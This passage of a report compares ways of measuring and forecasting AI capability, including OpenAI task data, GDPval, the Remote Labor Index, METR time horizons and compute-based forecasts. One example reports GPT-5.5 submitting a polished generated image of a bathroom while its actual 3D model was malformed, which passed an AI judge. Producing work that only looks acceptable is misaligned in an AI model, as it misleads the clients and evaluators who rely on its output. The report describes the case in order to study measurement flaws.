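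### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI based its measure on what people in its research organisation, including managers and infrastructure staff, asked coding agents to do in their daily work, rather than on tasks designed for the measure. In the method it described in September 2026, an AI classifier decided whether the agent had succeeded at each task. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those with an uncertain outcome.

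Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes can make the reported success rate misleading. If agents succeed at 35 of 100 tasks, fail at 35, and have unclear results on the other 30, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 65%.

For its November report, OpenAI updated the method and counted the tasks that agents completed on their own. It estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

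Success depended heavily on the kind of work. The table's figures for technical questions and building environments come from the Russian site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and the rest come from OpenAI.

| Task | Completed by agents alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
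| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

Broader categories show a similar pattern. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and only 43% of research infrastructure tasks between August and October.

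Agents can do more with human help. In September OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which works under human direction and can do some well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. A person intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents had completed successfully over the previous six months.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, meaning that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Anthropic's percentage is a share of all the work, whereas OpenAI's is a share of the tasks people gave to agents. If a team gives 30 of its 100 tasks to agents,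 which complete 15, the agents have a success rate of 50% but have done only 15% of the work.

### GDPval: comparing AI with experts

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers many more professions, with 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Its tasks are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years of experience. Experts compare the AI's work with a human professional's work on the same task.

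In the first results, from October 2025, the best models were approaching the quality of the experts' work, and performance was improving roughly linearly. This can be consistent with METR's exponential trend. In METR's formula with a slope of 1, the odds of success at a given task double whenever the time horizon doubles. An agent that starts with a 20% chance of success would then reach 33%, 50%, 67% and 80% over four doublings, which is close to a straight line, though the rise must flatten as it approaches 100%.

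Patwardhan and colleagues also found that models did better when given more context about the task. In a real job, people often have to find that context themselves, so a GDPval score may overstate how well a model would do if it had to work out what was needed.

### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure based on paid projects that freelancers had already completed. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the researchers started with 550 projects and kept 240, including floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The index leaves out physical work and jobs that require direct contact with a client, such as tutoring.

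The AI gets the same brief and files as the freelancer. Three reviewers compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

When the index launched, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5, because reviewers had judged only 218 of its projects by then. If the 240 projects were a random sample of such work, the 95% interval for Fable 5 would be about 12–21%.

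The increase can't be credited entirely to better models. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the newer models used stronger software, and a second agent criticised their work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The maximum budget per project also rose from $30 to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5, which is not far below the $200 that a client paid for the median project. These changes are reasonable for measuring how much freelance work AI can do, but they make it harder to tell how much the models themselves improved.

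The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the human reviewers with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge to match the human verdicts on four earlier systems, which had a combined automation rate of 3.3%. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9% and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, more than twice the human figures. The judge ranked the models almost correctly, but a forecaster relying on it would have seen a nearly sixfold improvement from the earlier systems to Opus 4.8, when the real improvement was about 2.5-fold.

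The AI judge failed partly because it could not use professional software well enough to inspect the work. For one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed, which a reviewer could notice only by opening the 3D model.

OpenAI's classifier could have a similar bias, which would exaggerate the improvement on the company's research tasks since March. The error is probably smaller, because checking whether a training run has started is easier than checking whether a client would accept a floor plan.

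Results also depend on whether a measure gives partial credit. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average against a list of criteria. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the newer versions of those two, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A model that does two-thirds of every task correctly can score high on average without completing any task to a professional standard.

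### Do these results contradict the benchmark trend?

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* argues that forecasts based on METR's benchmark greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. Naam estimates current models' 80% time horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, assuming that the horizon doubles with every five points. In company data, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The corresponding benchmark estimates are roughly nine hours and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

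Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. He thinks benchmarks miss the messiness of real work because their designers favour tasks that a computer can score. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied.

The measures are hard to compare because they define their terms differently, as the table shows. The table includes the Remote Labor Index because it also records human working time.

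| Measure | Human time | Who judges success | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's original suite | Skilled people with little background in the project, or estimates | A computer | None |
| OpenAI's research tasks | Estimates | An AI classifier, in the September method | None in the November headline figures |
| Remote Labor Index | The freelancer who did the project | Human reviewers | None after the brief |

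How OpenAI defines human time could explain much of the gap. It describes its estimates only as the time "a human" would take. If that means its own researchers, who know the company's systems, familiarity alone could reduce Naam's 33-fold gap to between two- and sevenfold, since METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. The gap stays as large as Naam says if the estimates are for a skilled newcomer. Naam accepts that familiarity could account for a factor of up to ten.

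The choice of an 80% success rate also matters. One can estimate both horizons by fitting METR's formula to OpenAI's success rates for two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two ranges:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon barely grew, as Naam argues, but the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is slower than the 3.6 months METR reported in November but still fast. The 80% estimates are much less reliable because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than the ones used to fit it, so the close match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck. If October's success rate on the longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would change by only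 about five minutes.

Large gaps between kinds of work are also normal. METR (2026) applied its method to other fields and found that horizons were similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer-use tasks. Naam's gap could therefore be real even if METR measured its own tasks correctly. A horizon measured on one kind of work may not apply to another.

A time horizon makes no sense for some work. In the Remote Labor Index, AI is no less successful at projects that take people longer. Models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music. METR mentions a related result from OpenAI, which found no correlation between a task's price and a model's success rate on the SWE-Lancer benchmark.

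Naam is right that a company shouldn't use a benchmark horizon to decide which research tasks it can safely leave to an agent. He has weaker evidence for his claim that real-world progress is much slower. Google has published data for only one period, and OpenAI's trend covers a few months in which the tasks were changing.

### When people delegate different tasks

SPEC and METR announce a new version when they change their tasks, but OpenAI's measure changes without announcement whenever researchers decide to use agents for something new. Infobae reports that OpenAI warns that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate.

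An example with two kinds of task shows how large this effect could be. The October success rates come from OpenAI, and the other numbers are invented.

| Task | Share of tasks, March | Success, March | Share of tasks, October | Success, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 20% | 60% | 50% | 79% |
| Writing code that serves models | 80% | 10% | 50% | 25% |
| All tasks | 100% | 20% | 100% | 52% |

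The overall success rate rose by 32 percentage points from March to October, but half of that improvement came from researchers giving agents more of the work they are good at. With the same mix of tasks as in March, the October rate would have been only 36%.

Changes in the tasks researchers delegate could raise or lower the average success rate. OpenAI's September report shows that researchers' use of agents for technical help and monitoring grew notably between January and August. Agents are most successful at these tasks, so this would raise the average. But researchers also began to delegate higher-level work, which would probably lower it. If people always give agents tasks at the limit of what the agents can do, the success rate could stay the same while the agents improve a lot.

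OpenAI could correct for part of this by calculating the success rate with fixed weights for each kind of task, or with average weights, as in Nordhaus's ideal index. Reweighting wouldn't help if the tasks within a category became harder. To detect that, the company could save a sample of old requests, along with the code as it was at the time, and give them to each new model. These tasks would gradually become less typical of what researchers do.

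GDPval and the Remote Labor Index use fixed tasks, so changes in delegation can't affect their scores, but the tasks can stop representing the labour market as it changes. If clients stop paying freelancers for logos because AI can make them, an index that still includes logos will overstate how much of the remaining freelance work AI can do.

OpenAI also tried a measure that doesn't require sorting tasks. It asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 40% of their team's staff and 30% of its computing power. But these answers also depend on how people work. By October the agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May. As teams organise more of their work around agents, losing them does more harm, even if the agents don't improve.

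## How well the two kinds of metric predict each other

If a hardware-based metric reliably predicted the function-based ones, forecasters could skip most tests of AI and forecast only computing, which is easier because companies order chips and plan data centres years in advance. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 use a single model to examine how closely the two kinds of metric move together. The link looks strong while training methods improve at a steady pace. Hardware-based metrics have been less predictive since 2024, when progress on several function-based metrics sped up.

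### Six ways to forecast a benchmark score

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways of predicting how the best language models would score on a benchmark. Each method starts from either the logarithm of a model's training compute or simply its release date. The one-step methods use an S-shaped curve, like the ECI's, to go directly from the date or compute to the score. The two-step methods first fit a straight line from the date or compute to a general measure of capability, and then an S-shaped curve from capability to the score. Pimpale and colleagues tried two such measures:

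- **PC-1** is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. It plays much the same role as the ECI.
- **Elo** is a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one.

The extra step makes better use of scarce data, because only a few models have ever led the field, but every model with a rating and a score can help fit the second curve.

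Pimpale and colleagues tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups and predicted each group after the first from all the groups before it. The table shows the typical error for leading models, in percentage points.

| Route to the score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
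| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two most accurate methods start from the date, which is a proxy for everything that improves over time, including algorithms. Training compute is only one of those things.

Training compute predicted scores better than release date in another test, which covered all the models and used a single curve to relate each measure to the score. The typical error was 10.2 points for compute and 14.6 for release date. This is probably because developers release small models alongside large ones, and release date doesn't distinguish between them. Compute therefore seems more useful for comparing models from the same period, and release date for following the best models over time.

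Neither result is strong evidence about long-range forecasts. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, and few of the 38 models were ever in the lead. The compute figures also covered only pre-training.

For their real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo from release date and then benchmark score from Elo, because developers no longer published the training compute of most leading models. They made separate forecasts for agents with simple software and for agents with the best available software. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with their simple software and 62.2% with the best public software.

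| Benchmark | January 2026, simple software | January 2026, best software |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering, human expert = 1) | 0.73 | – |

Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified. That is six points below the forecast of 87%, a smaller miss than the method's typical error of 9.5 points, but one result can't show whether the method works. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecast to be too low, because their method left out the extra computing that reasoning models use.

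Some of the forecasts are too vague for any result to count against them. The central date for AI to match experts on RE-Bench was December 2026, but the 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

### Time horizons if compute growth slows

Forecasting from the date assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue, so it can't show what would happen if companies bought fewer chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to answer that question for METR's time horizon, the human working time of tasks that an agent completes half the time. They began with:

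Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the training methods, so A × C is effective compute. F can be any smooth function. In terms of growth rates, the equation becomes:

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

The term γ (gamma) is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.

Whitfill and colleagues then needed an account of why A grows. They assumed that researchers find better methods by running experiments:

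dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute spent on experiments. A higher β (beta) means that new ideas get harder to find as methods improve, and a higher λ (lambda) means that extra experiments produce more ideas. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. This rate can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run:

growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

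If training and experiments each take a constant share of a company's research compute, C and E both grow at the same rate as the total. The growth of the horizon is then:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of research compute

Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ was constant too, which makes the horizon's growth rate proportional to that of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would then lengthen the horizon's doubling time from seven months to 14.

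One check of whether γ is constant used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in horizons within the families, and 95% after an adjustment for models with an inefficient balance of size and data. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. The check is useful, but two families are a small sample, and most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks. The largest models also had slightly shorter horizons than the line predicts.

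Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its spending to 2030, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. They forecast a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 under the simple trend. At 80% success, their forecast is seven years later than the simple trend implies.

A slowdown in compute growth delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. Suppose one milestone is six doublings away and another is eight, with a doubling every seven months. If compute growth halves after five doublings, each later doubling takes 14 months. The nearer milestone needs one more doubling and arrives seven months late, while the farther one needs three more and arrives 21 months late.

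The delays would be longer if γ fell as models grew. In a version of the forecast that allows for this, the delay to a one-week horizon rises from two years to seven.

The proportional relationship depends heavily on leaving researchers out of the equation for A. Adding human researchers changes little. With estimates for OpenAI, halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Adding AI researchers could change much more, because better models would then speed up the search for better methods even if compute growth stayed the same. Whitfill and colleagues explicitly assume that this does not happen.

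Their starting point has also weakened. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, draws attention to the faster growth in version 1.1 of METR's suite, which was published two months after their paper. In that version, horizons grew about twice as fast for models released since 2024 as over the whole period since 2019. If horizon growth were strictly proportional to compute growth, research compute would have had to grow about twice as fast as before. The equation still gives a reasonable estimate of the effect of a slowdown, other things being equal, but horizon growth can evidently change for other reasons.

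### Advantages that fade and advantages that last

How well compute predicts performance also depends on the choice of function-based metric. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares two developers. One increases its spending on training compute exponentially, and the other spends the same amount every year. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better algorithms, so effective compute grows exponentially for both, but faster for the first.

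Fogelson and colleagues call a metric "meek" if the gap between such developers eventually disappears:

P(bᵗ × C₀) − P(aᵗ × C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

P is performance as a function of effective compute, C₀ is the compute both start with, and b and a are the yearly growth factors, where b > a > 1. If the gap doesn't disappear, the metric is "mighty".

Any metric with a maximum is meek, because both developers approach the same limit. A metric without a maximum that grows reasonably regularly is meek only if it grows more slowly than log(log C). This is because the difference between the logarithms of the two developers' compute, C, increases by the same amount every year. If we take logarithms again, the difference settles at a constant, log(log b ÷ log a). The gap closes on a metric that grows even more slowly.

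A worked example using constants from Fogelson and colleagues' appendix shows how two measures of the same ability can lead to opposite conclusions. Two developers both start with a time horizon of six minutes. The bigger spender's effective compute grows 11.4-fold a year, and its horizon doubles every seven months. The other developer's effective compute grows 3.8-fold a year, so its horizon doubles about every 13 months.

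| Years | Horizon, rising budget | Horizon, fixed budget | One-hour tasks completed, rising budget | One-hour tasks completed, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 12% | 12% |
| 4 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 89% | 56% |
| 8 | 1,300 hours | 18 hours | 99.8% | 92% |
| 12 | 150,000 hours | 250 hours | over 99.9% | 99% |

By year 12, a customer who only needs one-hour tasks has little reason to pay for the more expensive model, but for a customer who wants to hand over ever longer projects, the difference between the models grows every year. All four columns come from the same curve, so they differ only in what they measure.

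The gap between the models also depends on task length. In year 8, their success rates differ by only about eight percentage points on one-hour tasks, but are 95% and 34% on 40-hour tasks. Success at 40-hour tasks is also a meek metric, so that gap will close later.

Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. If an agent has a probability ε of failing at each step, independently of the others, the number of steps it can complete half the time is about 0.69 ÷ ε. Reducing ε from 1% to 0.1% only raises success at a single step from 99% to 99.9%, but it extends the task from 69 steps to 693. Win rates in chess can likewise hide improvement. A cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion, and a program's playing strength can keep rising even though its win rate against people can't exceed 100%.

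The horizons in the table are illustrative, and real ones have grown faster. The example also assumes that both developers use the same algorithms. A company that keeps its best methods secret would hold its lead for longer. The gap on a meek metric can be large for years before it closes, as in year 4.

Fogelson and colleagues argue that export controls on chips can preserve a lead over a rival in abilities that have no ceiling, but only delay the rival when the ability has one, such as reliably completing one dangerous task. Compute also eventually stops predicting performance on any test with a maximum score. At year 12, for example, developers whose effective compute differs by a factor of several hundred thousand have almost the same success rate on one-hour tasks.

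### Seven systems with both measures

To estimate the relationship between training compute and time horizons directly, a forecaster needs systems with both figures. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) searched the public record up to 12 August 2026 for both figures on 62 selected systems, some closed and some with open weights (parameters that anyone can download).

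| | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 27 | 35 |
| With an estimate of training compute | 8 | 35 |
| With a METR time horizon | 26 | 0 |
| With both | 7 | 0 |

Only seven of the 62 systems had both measures. Companies have stopped disclosing compute for the models METR tests, and none of the 2026 closed models in the sample had a compute estimate. Forecasters can't treat the missing data as random, because they vary with company policy and release date. Costa's sample doesn't include every system, but the pattern is too regular to be a chance result of which systems were included.

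METR could fill part of the gap by testing open-weight models whose compute is known. But compute might relate to horizon differently in these models than in closed ones, and most of them are some way behind the leading models.

Costa also examined how METR's versions 1.0 and 1.1 fit together, using seven systems with a horizon on both:

log₂(new horizon) = α + 1.206 × log₂(old horizon)

With a slope of 1.206, each doubling of a horizon on the old suite corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, so the same models appear to improve 21% faster. If the slope were 1, every horizon would change by the same factor and the growth rate would stay the same.

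METR's published trends fit this well. The doubling time for models released since 2023 was 165 days in version 1.0. Dividing by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to the 131 in version 1.1. For models released since 2024, the same calculation turns 109 days into 90, and version 1.1 gives 89. Nearly all the difference between the two versions could come from the change of tasks. The trends and the slope rely on some of the same models, so this isn't independent confirmation. The change of tasks also doesn't explain the faster growth after 2023 that both versions show.

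The slope is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390, which would turn 165 days into anything from 119 to 162. METR would need about 31 shared systems to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change of scale. Costa's other example, which compares the knowledge test MMLU with its harder successor MMLU-Pro, would need about 23. These numbers assume that the extra systems resemble the existing ones. Choosing systems with a wider range of abilities would reduce the number required.

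Whether the scale changes at all can depend on whether the scores are expressed as log odds or percentages. In the MMLU comparison, the slope is 0.976 with log odds, as in the ECI's equation, and 1.312 with percentages. A forecaster who links benchmark versions needs to choose how to express the scores before looking at the result.

Most of the evidence also comes from METR's suite, which supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit. These results share tasks and scoring methods, so an error in the suite would affect many of them at once. Costa doesn't blame METR for this reliance, and credits its detailed records with making the audit possible.

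### Faster progress without faster growth in training compute

Despite these gaps in the data, several function-based metrics show that progress sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four of them: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML. The study fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each metric and tested how well they predicted the next six months, repeating the test as each new result came in.

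Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions on those three. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the current growth rate is less certain than the acceleration.

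WeirdML was the only one of the four metrics that a single straight line fitted best. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that developers have not focused on in recent training. The WeirdML data also include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. The other three metrics consist largely of programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning, so other abilities may not have sped up as much.

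The estimated date and size of the acceleration differ between metrics. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that growth in the ECI became 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in the time horizon became 40% faster in October 2024.

Larger training runs don't seem to explain much of the later progress. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the 2025 gains on hard mathematics and science questions came largely without larger training runs. Hardware still played a part, because reasoning models use more compute to answer each question and developers spent more on reinforcement learning. A forecaster who tracked only the size of training runs would have missed both changes.

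The most detailed evidence comes from a single company, Anthropic. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining its internal data and interviewing its researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes models the company has not released.

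METR thought most of the acceleration by October 2026 came from Anthropic's use of AI in research. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* gives METR's rough estimate of AI's share as 80%. For late 2025, METR thought other causes probably played a large part. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause of the acceleration.

The 1.9 figure is less certain than its interval suggests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reasonable changes to the analysis give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR mentions that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. The index also favours tasks with checkable answers. Overall, METR judged that the true figure could be close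 to 1.3 or 3.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because in the public version Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. They have to rely on METR's judgment about compute in particular, since internal compute figures are among the data that companies guard most closely.

### Training compute and research compute

METR's finding about training compute leaves open whether Anthropic's total computing for research grew faster. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably did. If AI agents help researchers to produce more ideas, the company needs more computing to test them. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

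software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling the rate of progress takes 3.5 times as much labour, by people and AI combined, if research compute stays the same, but only twice as much if compute doubles too. In the second case, compute accounts for 45% of the acceleration. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration was less than half, compared with METR's 80%.

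This argument would also save part of Whitfill and colleagues' model, which uses total research compute, not just training compute. If a company runs many more experiments, progress could speed up even while training runs grow at their usual rate. But Tadepalli infers the increase in research compute largely from Anthropic's incentives, which are weaker evidence than a record of what the company did.

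The cause of the acceleration matters for Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the policy's threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase plausibly comes from AI rather than from more compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, though anyone who accepts Tadepalli's estimate could reasonably disagree. Deciding the question requires a function-based metric to measure the acceleration and a hardware-based metric to help identify its cause.

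### Forecasts from compute alone

A rough calculation shows how much a forecast from training compute can miss. Suppose capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. Each year, training compute grows fivefold and training methods become three times as efficient. The continuous growth rates are 1.61 a year for compute and 1.10 for methods, for a total of 2.71.

Now suppose capability starts to improve 1.9 times as fast, as METR estimated for Anthropic, while training compute keeps growing fivefold a year. The total must rise to 5.15, so methods must contribute 3.54, a 34-fold efficiency gain every year. A forecaster who still assumed a threefold gain would predict only about half of the progress, even with a perfect forecast of compute.

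Errors in the compute forecast would matter less. If training runs stop getting longer and compute growth falls from fivefold to 3.6-fold a year, the original total of 2.71 falls by 12%. It falls by 20% if progress in methods also slows in proportion, as Whitfill and colleagues assume.

The efficiency gain is also the less certain of the two. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some assumptions could change some estimates of it by nearly a factor of ten. A tenfold change in the yearly gain is a change of 2.3 on this scale, which is more than training compute contributes.

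A forecast from compute alone therefore also makes an unstated assumption about efficiency. It is most useful for questions about compute itself, such as how much a slowdown in chip purchases would delay a given horizon if research methods kept their usual relation to computing. To predict when AI will reach a certain ability, a forecaster has to estimate the efficiency gain from recent function-based results and revise the estimate as new results arrive. Forecasting from release dates requires no separate efficiency estimate because the trend combines all the causes of progress, but for the same reason it gives no warning when one of them speeds up.
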